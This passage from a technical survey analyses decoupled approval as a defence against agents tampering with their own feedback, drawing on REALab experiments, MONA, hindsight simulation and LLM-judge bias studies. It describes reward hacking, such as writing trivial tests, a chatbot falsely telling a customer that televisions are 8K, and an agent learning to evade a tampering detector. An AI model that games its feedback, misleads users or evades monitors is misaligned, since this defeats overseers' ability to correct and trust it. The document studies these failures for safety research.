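A policy can still cross the tipping point by chance. Suppose t is 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. On one step in 400, the agent both queries and executes tampering, and the resulting feedback of 10 raises t to about 0.12 in a single update. Without such a coincidence, t falls to about 0.04 within 50 steps, at which point a single coincidence is no longer enough to cross. The chance that a single early coincidence pushes the policy past the tipping point is therefore about one in ten. With a step size of 0.01, crossing would take about eight coincidences in quick succession. "High probability" thus depends on steps being small relative to L, as well as on tampering being rare.

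Exploration is a more serious problem, because tampering isn't rare when the published algorithms start training. The policy gradient version sets all parameters to zero, which in a standard softmax policy makes every action equally likely. With two actions, t starts at 0.5, and training makes tampering more likely. If only one action tampers and all the others have an approval of 1, a uniform policy needs at least 11 actions to start below the tipping point, or 101 if L is 100.

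The Q-learning version also acts at random on its first visit to a state, so tampering queries receive an average rating of 5 and desired queries receive 1. Even if the desired action then has the highest estimated value, the average rating for tampering queries stays at 1 or above until the exploration rate falls below 0.2, on the sixth visit. Importance weighting doesn't help because it leaves these averages unchanged.

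Earlier training can also make tampering more common. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which passed the test by cheating. The models then started reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. Two reached 80–90% during training, although the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. In a separate test with small models and 2,000 fine-tuning examples, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made cheating rise sharply earlier. The final rate was about 80% with every share for one model, but for two others it was lower with 5% than with the larger shares.

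These experiments show how easily training data can introduce the behavior, but they don't refute the conjecture, because ordinary training rewards cheating whenever it occurs and so has no such tipping point. A decoupled agent that reproduced the 1.2% share would be well below the tipping point for L = 10 but above it for L = 100.

The starting rate may also be a poor guide to what follows. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with exploitable loopholes. A model with a higher initial rate could take substantially longer to reach the point where at least half of its attempts used a loophole. The timing also depended on the order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task, the learning rate and chance. Choosing a better order for the same tasks let training run 96.6% longer before the model reached that point. These runs also used ordinary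 training, so they don't show where a decoupled agent's tipping point would lie, but they weaken any assurance based only on a low rate measured before training.

### When similar actions share the benefit

An action's rarity is hardest to judge when executing it also raises the ratings of similar actions. Suppose there are 20 variants of tampering, each with a probability of 1%, and executing any one of them adds 10 to the rating of a query about any of the 20. The agent almost never queries exactly the variant it executes. But it executes some variant on 20% of steps, so every tampering query gains 2 on average, which is twice the approval gap. Training therefore reinforces all 20 variants, even though the probability of each is far below the tipping point for a single action.

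The relevant probability is therefore that of the whole class. If the benefit varies with similarity, measured from 0 to 1, a query gains L times its average similarity to the executed actions. A language model rarely repeats a long text exactly, so strictly self-aggrandizing actions may hardly matter for it. But a supervisor who comes to favor a style or type of argument could raise the ratings of a large share of the model's outputs.

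Raters can also favor a whole class of actions without any influence from executed actions. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human feedback can reinforce brand promotion or political propaganda when such content correlates with answer quality. Decoupling would not help there, because the bias comes from the text the supervisor is rating.

### Keeping tampering rare

Designers can make tampering rare at the start, for instance with checks in the training environment that make it difficult. In the running example this is enough, since training then makes tampering rarer still. But the tipping point is the approval gap divided by L, and L can change. If an agent that tampers on 5% of steps finds a method that adds 100 instead of 10, the tipping point falls to 0.01, which is below the agent's current rate, so training makes tampering more common.

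Kumar and colleagues note that large, long-lasting tampering may be easier to restrict in advance, but any search that optimizes observed feedback also selects for it more strongly. When effects last one step, the danger depends on the product of L and t, so tampering that is ten times as strong but happens a tenth as often is no more dangerous.

That trade-off no longer holds when the effect of tampering lasts. If one act raises the ratings of later tampering queries for ten steps, and repeated acts don't raise them further, the tipping point falls from 0.1 to about 0.0105. If the effect is permanent, a single act is enough, so keeping the probability small "at each step" protects only against corruption that fades. An agent that tampers with probability 0.001 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps, after which every tampering query receives the full 10.

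Designers could also keep the policy close to the starting policy, commonly by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the starting policy tampers with probability 0.001, a policy must diverge from it by at least 0.37 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of KL divergence) to reach t = 0.1. A strict limit under 0.37 nats would keep the agent below the tipping point, but might also prevent it from learning much.

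*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested KL penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning. Without a penalty, a model trained with a prompt that cast it as a programmer exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases. A strong penalty suppressed the exploit, but largely by blocking useful learning, since accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method applied the penalty only to the model's behavior under its default prompt, which suppressed the exploit while keeping the gain in accuracy.

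Everitt and colleagues offer another way to stop a policy from concentrating on one corrupt option: a quantilizing agent that picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. They tested it in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good tiles, the agent earned an average true reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for Q-learning. With only one good tile and the same threshold, it earned 0.05. In decoupled approval, choosing evenly among at least 11 highly rated actions would keep any single action below the tipping point for L = 10, but a class of similar actions could together still exceed it.

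Checks on execution can remove the tipping point. If a supervisor blocks 90% of executed tampering, regardless of the query, tampering queries gain at most 1 on average, which is no more than the approval gap. Decoupling also allows a stricter arrangement, in which a fixed, cautious policy chooses the executed actions while the agent learns only from its queries. If the cautious policy tampers on 1% of steps, tampering queries gain only 0.1, even if the learning policy would tamper half the time. However, the agent then gathers ratings only in states the cautious policy reaches, and the protection ends if training continues after the learned policy starts choosing the executed actions.

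A bounded rating scale limits L. If no rating can exceed 1, an action with a true approval of 0 can at best tie with one already rated 1. The limit helps less when the true approvals are close. If the supervisor would rate the desired action 0.6 and tampering 0.5, tampering can still raise its own rating by 0.5, and training favors it once t exceeds 0.2.

Most of these measures require the designer to estimate how often the agent tampers, or to recognize tampering well enough to block it.

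## Evaluators who see what was executed

An evaluator who knows what the agent did may rate a query differently because of it, even if nobody interferes with the recorded score. The corrupt feedback model assumes that this does not happen. If the change in rating differs between queries, feedback leaks even when the queried and executed actions are drawn independently, as with other corruption that depends on the query. The numerical examples below are derived from the published update rule unless they come from a named study.

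### How the executed action reaches the evaluator

Decoupled approval lets supervisors rate queries later, and by then they may have read the log or used what the agent produced. A person who rates their own assistant will usually know what it did.

Evaluators also have a good reason to look at the executed action. To rate an action the agent never took, they have to imagine its results, and the executed action shows how the environment actually responds. If the agent tried to open a file that turned out to be missing, knowing this helps the evaluator rate every query that involves the file.

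Uesato and colleagues mention ways to make this task easier, such as asking about goals instead of motor commands, or using amplification, in which the learned agent helps the supervisor. Amplification could reintroduce the problem if the copy of the agent helping the supervisor remembers what the acting copy did and tells the supervisor.

### Mood, contrast, persuasion and evidence

A change in the evaluator's mood causes no leakage if it shifts every rating equally. If a successful action pleases the evaluator and raises every rating by 2, the extra 2 points cancel like any other query-independent corruption. They cancel only partially if the scale has a maximum, because the evaluator can then raise a poor query's rating but not a perfect one's, which narrows the gap between them.

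Contrast causes leakage because the evaluator judges the queried action by comparing it with the executed one. Suppose the desired action is a plain, accurate answer with an approval of 1, and the alternative is a showy, less accurate answer with an approval of 0. The table compares two kinds of contrast. With even contrast, the evaluator exaggerates the difference in approval between the queried and executed actions by half. With one-sided contrast, a plain answer loses 3 points if the evaluator has just seen a showy one, and other approvals don't change.

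| Executed action | Queried action | No contrast | Even contrast | One-sided contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain | Showy | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Showy | Plain | 1 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Showy | Showy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected update at p = 0.5 | | +0.25 | +0.375 | −0.125 |

Symmetric contrast is harmless here because it widens the gap between the two answers and speeds up learning in the right direction. But one-sided contrast trains the agent to give showy answers once it gives them more than a third of the time. The danger therefore comes from evaluators who compare actions by something other than how much they truly approve of them, such as polish.

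Anchoring pulls the queried action's rating towards the executed action's score. If every rating moves halfway towards that score, the gap between the plain and showy answers shrinks to 0.5 and learning takes twice as long. The size of the score does not matter, even if tampering inflated it to 10, because it adds the same amount to every query's rating. But an evaluator might instead reuse the executed action's score only for queries that resemble that action. In the running example, a tampering query would then receive 5, halfway between 0 and 10, when the executed action was also tampering, and training would favor tampering once the agent did it on more than 20% of steps.

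An executed action can also affect feedback by persuading the evaluator. For example, an agent might run an aggressive sales campaign and show the evaluator a rise in orders, leading the evaluator to rate all such campaigns more highly. This is a self-aggrandizing action that works through the evaluator's beliefs, so the tipping point calculated earlier applies.

Real evidence about the query improves the rating, but it too makes the rating depend on the executed action. Suppose a flawed action deserves a rating of 0, but an evaluator who has not seen it tried would give it 2 because it sounds good. The desired action gets 1. When the agent has just executed the flawed action, the evaluator has seen it fail and correctly rates a query about it 0. If the agent executes the flawed action with probability t, queries about it receive 2(1 − t) on average. Training makes the action more common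 when t is below 0.5 and rarer when t is above 0.5, so the agent ends up choosing it about half of the time. Without any evidence, the agent would learn to choose it always. If the evaluator remembered the failure, later ratings would also be correct, and the agent would learn to stop choosing the action.

An action that only appears to succeed affects the same ratings, but in the opposite direction. Independent sampling can't filter out false evidence while keeping real evidence, because evaluators get both from the executed action. The designer has to decide whether evaluators should see outcomes at all.

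### The case against showing outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues argue that approval should not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences, and they make this a requirement of their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). An overseer may put great effort into predicting whether an action will help, even setting up a prediction market or a research project, but should not wait to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues worry that an agent trained on outcomes can find a multi-step plan that earns high reward for reasons no overseer understands. If the ratings reflect outcomes, training reinforces such plans even when it is myopic.

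In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which the system scored on those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model the kind of plan the researchers have in mind, which was to write correct but very simple tests that its programs could pass without solving the problem. With the same rewards, myopic training produced a lower observed reward but better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests. The researchers repeated each kind of training ten times.

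In the loan task, an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. After ordinary training, the model scored above the best score possible without nationality, while after MONA training it roughly matched that score. The model also began to use nationality under myopic training when approval came from a frozen policy that completed the task.

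Farquhar and colleagues do not treat the choice as all or nothing. They rank ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer delegates the prediction to someone more capable, such as a prediction market.
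4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and rates the action by the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. The third already carries a risk, because traders in a prediction market might notice a hidden trick and correctly predict a high reward without telling the overseer about the trick.

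### The case for hindsight

Ratings given without outcomes also have a weakness, because they reward an agent for making its advice sound good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and courses. Someone who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims shape that prediction. As training on immediate ratings continued in the shopping simulations, users' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution they needed.

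Their alternative is hindsight simulation. After the conversation, a simulated user makes a decision and a language model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television is not 8K. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. The simulation may use the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as it does not treat the chatbot's claims as facts. Errors in that model are then independent of what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them.

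Liang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people. Participants received a requirement, consulted a chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, and decided whether to buy. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item that did not meet the requirement. If the item met the requirement, utility was the lowest price of any such item divided by the price paid.

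| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The study tested the finished chatbots on real people, who could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they learned what they had bought. But the ratings used in training came from a language model playing the part of a user, and the answers that participants read were generated in advance.

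Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight addresses sycophancy, a bad action within a single step, but risks rewarding bad plans that span several steps. They would keep foresight-based ratings and deal with misleading single actions in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

The experiments on the two sides are compatible. A chatbot cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution, so the outcomes in the shopping study were hard to fake, whereas the model in the loan task could influence the frozen policy that produced the outcome. Hindsight therefore helps most when the agent can mislead people about an outcome but can't control the outcome or how it appears. If the agent can control either, the advantage may disappear.

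Decoupled approval can use simulated outcomes without causing leakage. The simulator would start from the state before the agent acted and play out the query, so the rating would depend only on that state and the query, as the original proof requires. Evaluators cannot use the query's real outcome, because nobody carried out the query. The agent could still learn to make proposals that exploit flaws in the simulator, but the resulting error would be in the approval itself and would not depend on the executed action.

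### What short-sighted training leaves open

In MONA, the overseer rates the action that the agent takes, so the protection comes from myopic training rather than from a separate query. The agent therefore still has an incentive to cheat or tamper within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. This advice conflicts with making approval easy to give, since people find it more natural to rate a goal than a motor command. Uesato and colleagues note that a single high-level action could start a long sequence of low-level actions that tampers with the feedback, and they see this as a reason to add decoupling to myopic training.

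Another weakness is that MONA's results depend on good approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in one of the original test environments, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
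|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with oracle approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and oracle approval (exact approval calculated from the desired policy) come from results released with the original code, not new training runs. Heath contributed the learned overseer, which consisted of two classifiers. One estimated the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and the agent received the difference as its reward.

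The learned overseer's result provides little evidence about safety. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes, whereas the original runs lasted about a million steps. Most configurations had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so longer training might produce either the intended behavior or renewed hacking. None of these experiments used a separately sampled query, so they do not test decoupled approval either.

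### Automated judges that see several outputs

When the evaluator is a language model, a system may put several of the agent's outputs into the same prompt. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) rewards each answer by comparing it with the same policy's other answers to the same question. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a judge that ranks all the correct answers to a problem in a single pass. When the judge scored the same eight answers to each of 500 problems four times, the variance of the rewards was 37.6% lower with joint ranking than with separate scoring.

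A decoupled system that judged its queries in batches might place executed actions in the same prompt. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the other items in its prompt. They sorted the same 2,000 items into different random batches of 25 and gave them to five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. When the models judged harmful comments and graded short answers, regrouping the items changed 11–22% of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than minor changes such as rewording the instruction. Four larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions. Agreement with human labels hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy check could miss the effect.

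Their items were unrelated to one another, whereas a decoupled system's queries and executed actions come from the same policy. Random changes in the verdict would only add noise to training. For feedback to leak, the executed action would have to improve the verdict on some queries more than others, such as those that resemble it.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) offers some evidence of such an effect. Language-model judges chose among three answers, the third from a model closely related to one of the other two. Across all prompts, the third answer took votes mainly from the related model's answer. The effect was weaker within single prompts, where two of the four judges still showed it, so part of it may arise because related models do well on the same prompts.

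A judge that marked down queries resembling the executed action would penalize whatever the agent did most often. Suppose a match lowers the query's rating by 2 points in the running example, and tampering has no other effect on the ratings. The desired query then receives 1 − 2p on average and the tampering query −2(1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.75. Training would keep the agent at this point, where it tampers on a quarter of steps, even though the judge never preferred tampering.

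Other judges may make the scores of related outputs more alike. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scored several solutions jointly, based on how plausible a proposed set of error labels was under a language model. Earlier solutions and their labels acted as examples for later ones, and the joint score could be misleadingly high when every solution had the same label. A judge's earlier scores can have a similar influence if they stay in its context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes how this happens in practice, for example when the previous version's score is still attached to a revised answer.

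A bias that depends only on position is less serious. In a preliminary test for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), judges ranked responses shown in random order. When the responses varied only in humor, one judge ranked the first-shown response last in 39% of cases and another did so in 67%. If a system always shows the executed action first and the query second, a fixed penalty for position is the same for every query, so it cancels.

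### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to hide the executed action. The evaluator must then see the state from before the agent acted, since the new state may reveal the action. This requires the system to save a copy of that state for every query, and the evaluator loses any real evidence produced by the action. Hiding the action on only some steps also helps, if the choice of steps does not depend on the query. In the one-sided contrast example, training would never favor showy answers if evaluators saw the executed action on less than a third of steps.

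Someone still has to watch what the agent does, if only to stop it from causing damage. A developer could have one person monitor the executed actions and another rate the queries. This takes more staff, and the two must not discuss the agent's behavior, because even a factual message, such as a note that one method has just worked, can raise the ratings of some queries and not others. Separating the evaluators also does not protect against tampering that changes something they share, such as the written guidelines.

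With automated judges, the equivalent is a separate call for each query, with nothing about the executed action in the prompt. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared instructions to recover most of the extra cost. Shuffling the batch is not enough, since majority votes over nine orders still left 52–60% of the changed decisions. However, separate calls lose the stability of joint ranking.

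Showing evaluators a fixed reference could restore some of the feedback's independence from the executed action. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) deliberately anchors a judge by showing it one scored example from another task in the same category before it rates each of four candidate answers. The judge compares all four answers with the same example, so the choice of example does not depend on which answer it is rating. In decoupled approval, the reference would also have to be independent of the executed action.

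Hiding the executed action from the judge may not be enough if the agent and the judge read the same messages. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) examines this problem in multi-agent systems, where other agents' opinions can change both an answer and its rating. The researchers give the same opinions to the answering model and the judge, and measure the two effects separately.

Human-in-the-loop approval also prevents each step's action from influencing its own rating, though it makes the agent wait. It does not undo the influence of earlier actions. An evaluator persuaded by yesterday's action will still favor similar proposals today. Regularly bringing in new evaluators would limit this, but they would need training and would know less about the task.

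Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, go further and remove the human evaluator from training. Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers nobody reads. It works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
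3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can't earn reward by manipulating its readers, because it earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. The reward is a proper scoring rule, such as negative squared error, which is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

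This can make its predictions wrong when people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 25 actually earned 32.5 after people saw a prediction of 25.

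The oracle also learns slowly, because it trains only on hidden answers. If 1% of answers were hidden, it would need 100 questions on average to get one training example. It suits only questions whose answers an automated system can check, and someone must still make the check possible. For example, to learn whether a medical treatment works, people would have to try it even when the oracle's answer was hidden. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

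*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasure happens only in the world model that the system uses for planning. Users then give up no real answers, but the predictions depend on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads them.

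## What the published experiments measured

Most of the leaks described so far come from calculations. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval on neural networks that controlled a figure in a simulated 3D world. They compared agents whose query was always the executed action (ρ = 1) with agents that drew the query and executed action independently (ρ = 0). They tested no coupling rate in between, so their results show whether full decoupling reduced tampering, but not how much correlation an agent could tolerate.

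### Feedback stored in movable blocks

The experiments ran on REALab, a platform that Kumar and colleagues designed to imitate the structure of real tampering problems. REALab stores feedback in physical objects, called registers, inside the agent's world. Each register has a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the supervisor's rating, which the learning algorithm then reads. An agent that pushes or throws a block therefore changes its own feedback. Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback on the next step, while moving the base block corrupts it on every later step.

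Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that corruption in these environments depends on the query. The geometry of the registers could cause this. Suppose a register's value is the straight-line distance between its blocks, and the agent knocks one of them 12 units sideways. A rating stored as 5 then becomes 13, and a rating stored as 16 becomes 20. The lower rating gains more, so the gap between them shrinks from 11 to 7. This distortion slows learning but can't reverse it, because the higher rating stays higher. The agent's query also reaches the supervisor through a register, so in principle the agent could change which action the supervisor rates.

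An episode counts as tampering if observed and true feedback differ by more than 10 at any point. When nothing disturbs the register, they differ only by a little noise from the physics simulation. The measure does not depend on why a block moved, so an agent that trips over a register on its way to an apple counts the same as one that throws it.

The supervisor was also a neural network. Uesato and colleagues first trained an agent with secure rewards, which did not pass through the registers. They then used that agent's estimate of each action's value, minus the average over all actions, as the approval rating. They call this approver tampering-agnostic because it does not recognize tampering and is not designed to discourage it.

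The Q-learning agents were based on R2D2, a design that has a memory and trains on replayed experience, and the policy gradient agents were based on PPO. Each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps. The published figures are averages of two training runs, and the finished agents were measured over 5,000 episodes.

### Unlock Door

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

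| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without importance weighting | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning with importance weighting | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
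| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 2% | 14.4 |

Tampering fell most when the agents switched from planning ahead for rewards to myopic learning from approval, before any decoupling. An approval agent typically gathered apples until it came across a register, threw it to get a high rating, and then went back to the apples. It did not seek out registers to tamper with. Uesato and colleagues caution that the size of the drop depends on the task, since myopic learning alone may be enough to prevent tampering when the registers lie far from the best route.

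Decoupling reduced tampering further in both families of algorithms. For policy gradients, it lowered the rate from 18% to 6%, matching the agent with secure rewards. That agent had nothing to gain from moving a block, so its 6% measures how often an agent disturbs the registers by accident while doing the task.

Agents can tamper less often than this baseline if they are trained to avoid the blocks. A penalty for detected tampering cut the secure agent's tampering rate to 2% and lowered its return by only 0.4. The baseline also varies somewhat between agents. Two agents that learned by imitating a demonstrator, also without using the registers, tampered in 8% of episodes.

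The policy gradient result is good evidence that decoupling worked in this task, but it doesn't show that leakage was zero. In the copying model, leakage below the threshold slows learning without changing which action the agent learns, so a small leak could leave the final tampering rate at the baseline. A small leak would also have been hard to detect, because only 12 percentage points separate full coupling from the baseline and tampering rates varied by up to 3 points between training runs.

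The penalty for detected tampering failed when the agent's own feedback passed through the registers. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it had not been trained on. But a new agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

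### Why decoupled Q-learning stayed at 12%

Decoupled Q-learning with importance weighting still tampered twice as often as the secure agent. Sampling error in the evaluation can't explain this, since 5,000 episodes give a standard error of about half a percentage point. Differences between training runs could explain part of it. The reported variation of less than 3 percentage points is smaller than the 6-point gap, but two runs give only a rough estimate of the true spread.

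Uesato and colleagues tentatively suggest that importance weighting is less effective with neural networks, but they add that other explanations are possible. Removing the weighting raised tampering from 12% to 19%, so partly effective weighting would plausibly give a rate between 6% and 19%. This comparison is the closest the 3D experiments come to measuring leakage from a changing policy.

Alternatively, the agent may have tampered more because it was less skilled. Its return was 11.9, compared with 14.8 for the secure agent, and an agent that takes clumsier routes to the apples may knock into more blocks. Tampering could also have lowered the return, because time spent on the blocks leaves less time for collecting apples. A better baseline would be the same decoupled Q-learning agent with approval that bypassed the registers, but Uesato and colleagues do not report one. If that agent also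 tampered in 12% of episodes, leakage would not be needed to explain the gap.

Replayed experience could also contribute if the weights did not use each query's original probability. Corruption that depends on the query seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because the policy gradient agent faced the same registers and still matched the baseline. It can't be ruled out, though, because the two algorithms explore differently, and such corruption does more harm to a policy that tampers often early in training.

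### Random tabular problems

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They drew the rewards, transitions and corruption at random, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. An agent trained without corruption served as the approver. A learner succeeded if its true return was more than 80% of the approver's.

The decoupled policy gradient succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while the ordinary approval version succeeded on 35%. The ordinary version received higher observed approval on average but lower true approval, as the theory predicts. Because the decoupled version had no failures in 1,000 attempts, its failure rate on problems of this type is probably below about 0.3%.

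These results are stronger statistical evidence than the 3D results, but they support a narrower claim. They confirm that single-step averages can lead to good policies over a whole training run, which the proof alone does not guarantee. The problems met the conditions of the proof exactly, so the results don't show what happens when those conditions hold only approximately. The experiments also tested only policy gradients, so they have no bearing on the failure of unweighted Q-learning in the two-action simulation.

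### Seek-Avoid

In a second 3D task, Seek-Avoid, the agent gathers rewarding objects and avoids harmful ones. Here, Uesato and colleagues trained the approver to avoid tampering, using a penalty based on the difference between true and observed reward.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 68% | 1.6 |
| Approval Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
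| Decoupled Q-learning without importance weighting | 1% | 11.6 |
| Decoupled Q-learning with importance weighting | 3% | 13.4 |
| Approval policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 1% | 14.1 |

Every approval agent tampered rarely, with or without decoupling, so the task can't show whether decoupling helped. Uesato and colleagues think the approver's dislike of tampering may have outweighed the inflated ratings, or may have made ways of tampering harder to find.

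The results weaken the idea that clumsy agents always disturb more blocks. Approval Q-learning had the lowest return of the approval agents but tampered in only 1% of episodes. However, its approver was steering it away from the registers, so this result is only loosely comparable to Unlock Door.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a tampering-agnostic approver on Seek-Avoid. They report, without giving figures, that this approver tampered often when it acted as an agent, and that agents trained on its ratings did too. Decoupling can't correct this kind of error, because it protects the ratings from the executed action but still trains the agent to do whatever the approver rates highly.

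### When a constant offset does matter

The imitation agents in Unlock Door did well only when their feedback bypassed the registers. When the feedback passed through the registers, one version earned about half its previous return and another about a quarter. Uesato and colleagues think this was mostly because of how the registers worked. Random movements often displaced a block early in the episode, which shifted the feedback by a constant amount for the rest of it.

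A constant offset in the feedback only adds noise for approval agents, because they learn from comparisons between ratings. The imitation agents' feedback was the demonstrator's action, encoded as a whole number, so the same offset trained them to copy the wrong action.

### Limits and later work

The approver in these experiments was simulated, and it was fast, consistent and close to correct. A person giving one rating per second would need more than three years, nonstop, to give 100 million ratings. Uesato and colleagues point to related approval methods, without decoupling, that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. The simulated approver couldn't tire, be persuaded or change its standards after seeing what the agent did, so the experiments did not test leakage through the evaluator.

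The experiments also measured agents in the tasks the agents had trained on. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that well-designed checks kept from tampering during training might tamper once the checks were removed.

A limited search up to October 2026 found no replication of these experiments and no test of decoupled approval on a language model. The 3D results may be hard to replicate because those experiments used REALab, which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described as their internal platform when they announced the work. The experiments on random tabular problems don't need it. The closest later study is Heath's partial reproduction of MONA, which did not test decoupling.

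Other researchers have discussed the method without testing it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) discusses tampering and describes decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, which is based on individual actions instead of their results.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) place decoupled approval in a wider family of methods that train an agent to ignore any benefit it gets by changing a protected part of the world, such as its reward mechanism or its users' preferences. These methods calculate the agent's reward as if some baseline behavior had shaped that part instead. In decoupled approval, the baseline is a second sample from the agent's own policy. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt warn that standard convergence results apply only if the baseline does not depend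 on the current policy. Decoupled approval's baseline does depend on it, so the method needs its own convergence argument.

Their experiments used other baselines, such as random recommendations, in a simulated news service where users come to like whatever they are shown. Over 100 runs, these methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. Similarly, REALab's secure agent sometimes knocked into the blocks even though it had nothing to gain from doing so.

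## How much correlation is tolerable and how to measure it

A system whose queried and executed actions are nearly independent is nearly safe only if the corruption has a known maximum size, because a large enough corruption can make any remaining correlation harmful. Given that maximum, a designer can calculate how much correlation there can be before corruption overrides the supervisor's preferences, then test whether the sampling stays below that amount. The calculations here are again derived from the published update rule, except for results credited to a named study.

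### A general bound

Hold the state and policy fixed, and suppose that corruption depends on the executed action but not on the query. Let P(a | k) be the probability that the agent executes action a on a step where it queries k. The average corruption on queries about k is then m(k) = Σ P(a | k) × c̄(a), and for two queries k₁ and k₂,

m(k₂) − m(k₁) = Σ [P(a | k₂) − P(a | k₁)] × c̄(a).

Let D be the total variation distance, introduced earlier, between the two executed-action distributions. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences |P(a | k₂) − P(a | k₁)|, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, all of that probability moves from the least corrupting action to the most corrupting one. If R is the difference in average corruption between those two actions, then

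|m(k₂) − m(k₁)| ≤ R × D.

The supervisor's ranking of the two queries therefore survives in the average observed feedback if R × D is smaller than their approval gap.

In the copying model, D equals ρ. The running example has R = 10 and an approval gap of 1, so the condition is 10ρ < 1, the threshold calculated earlier. Because the copying model reaches this limit, no general bound based only on R and D can be tighter. The bound ignores the direction of the correlation, so it also covers negative correlation. When the agent is not allowed to execute the action it queried and has n equally likely actions, D is 1/(n − 1), which gives the same threshold of 11 actions as before.

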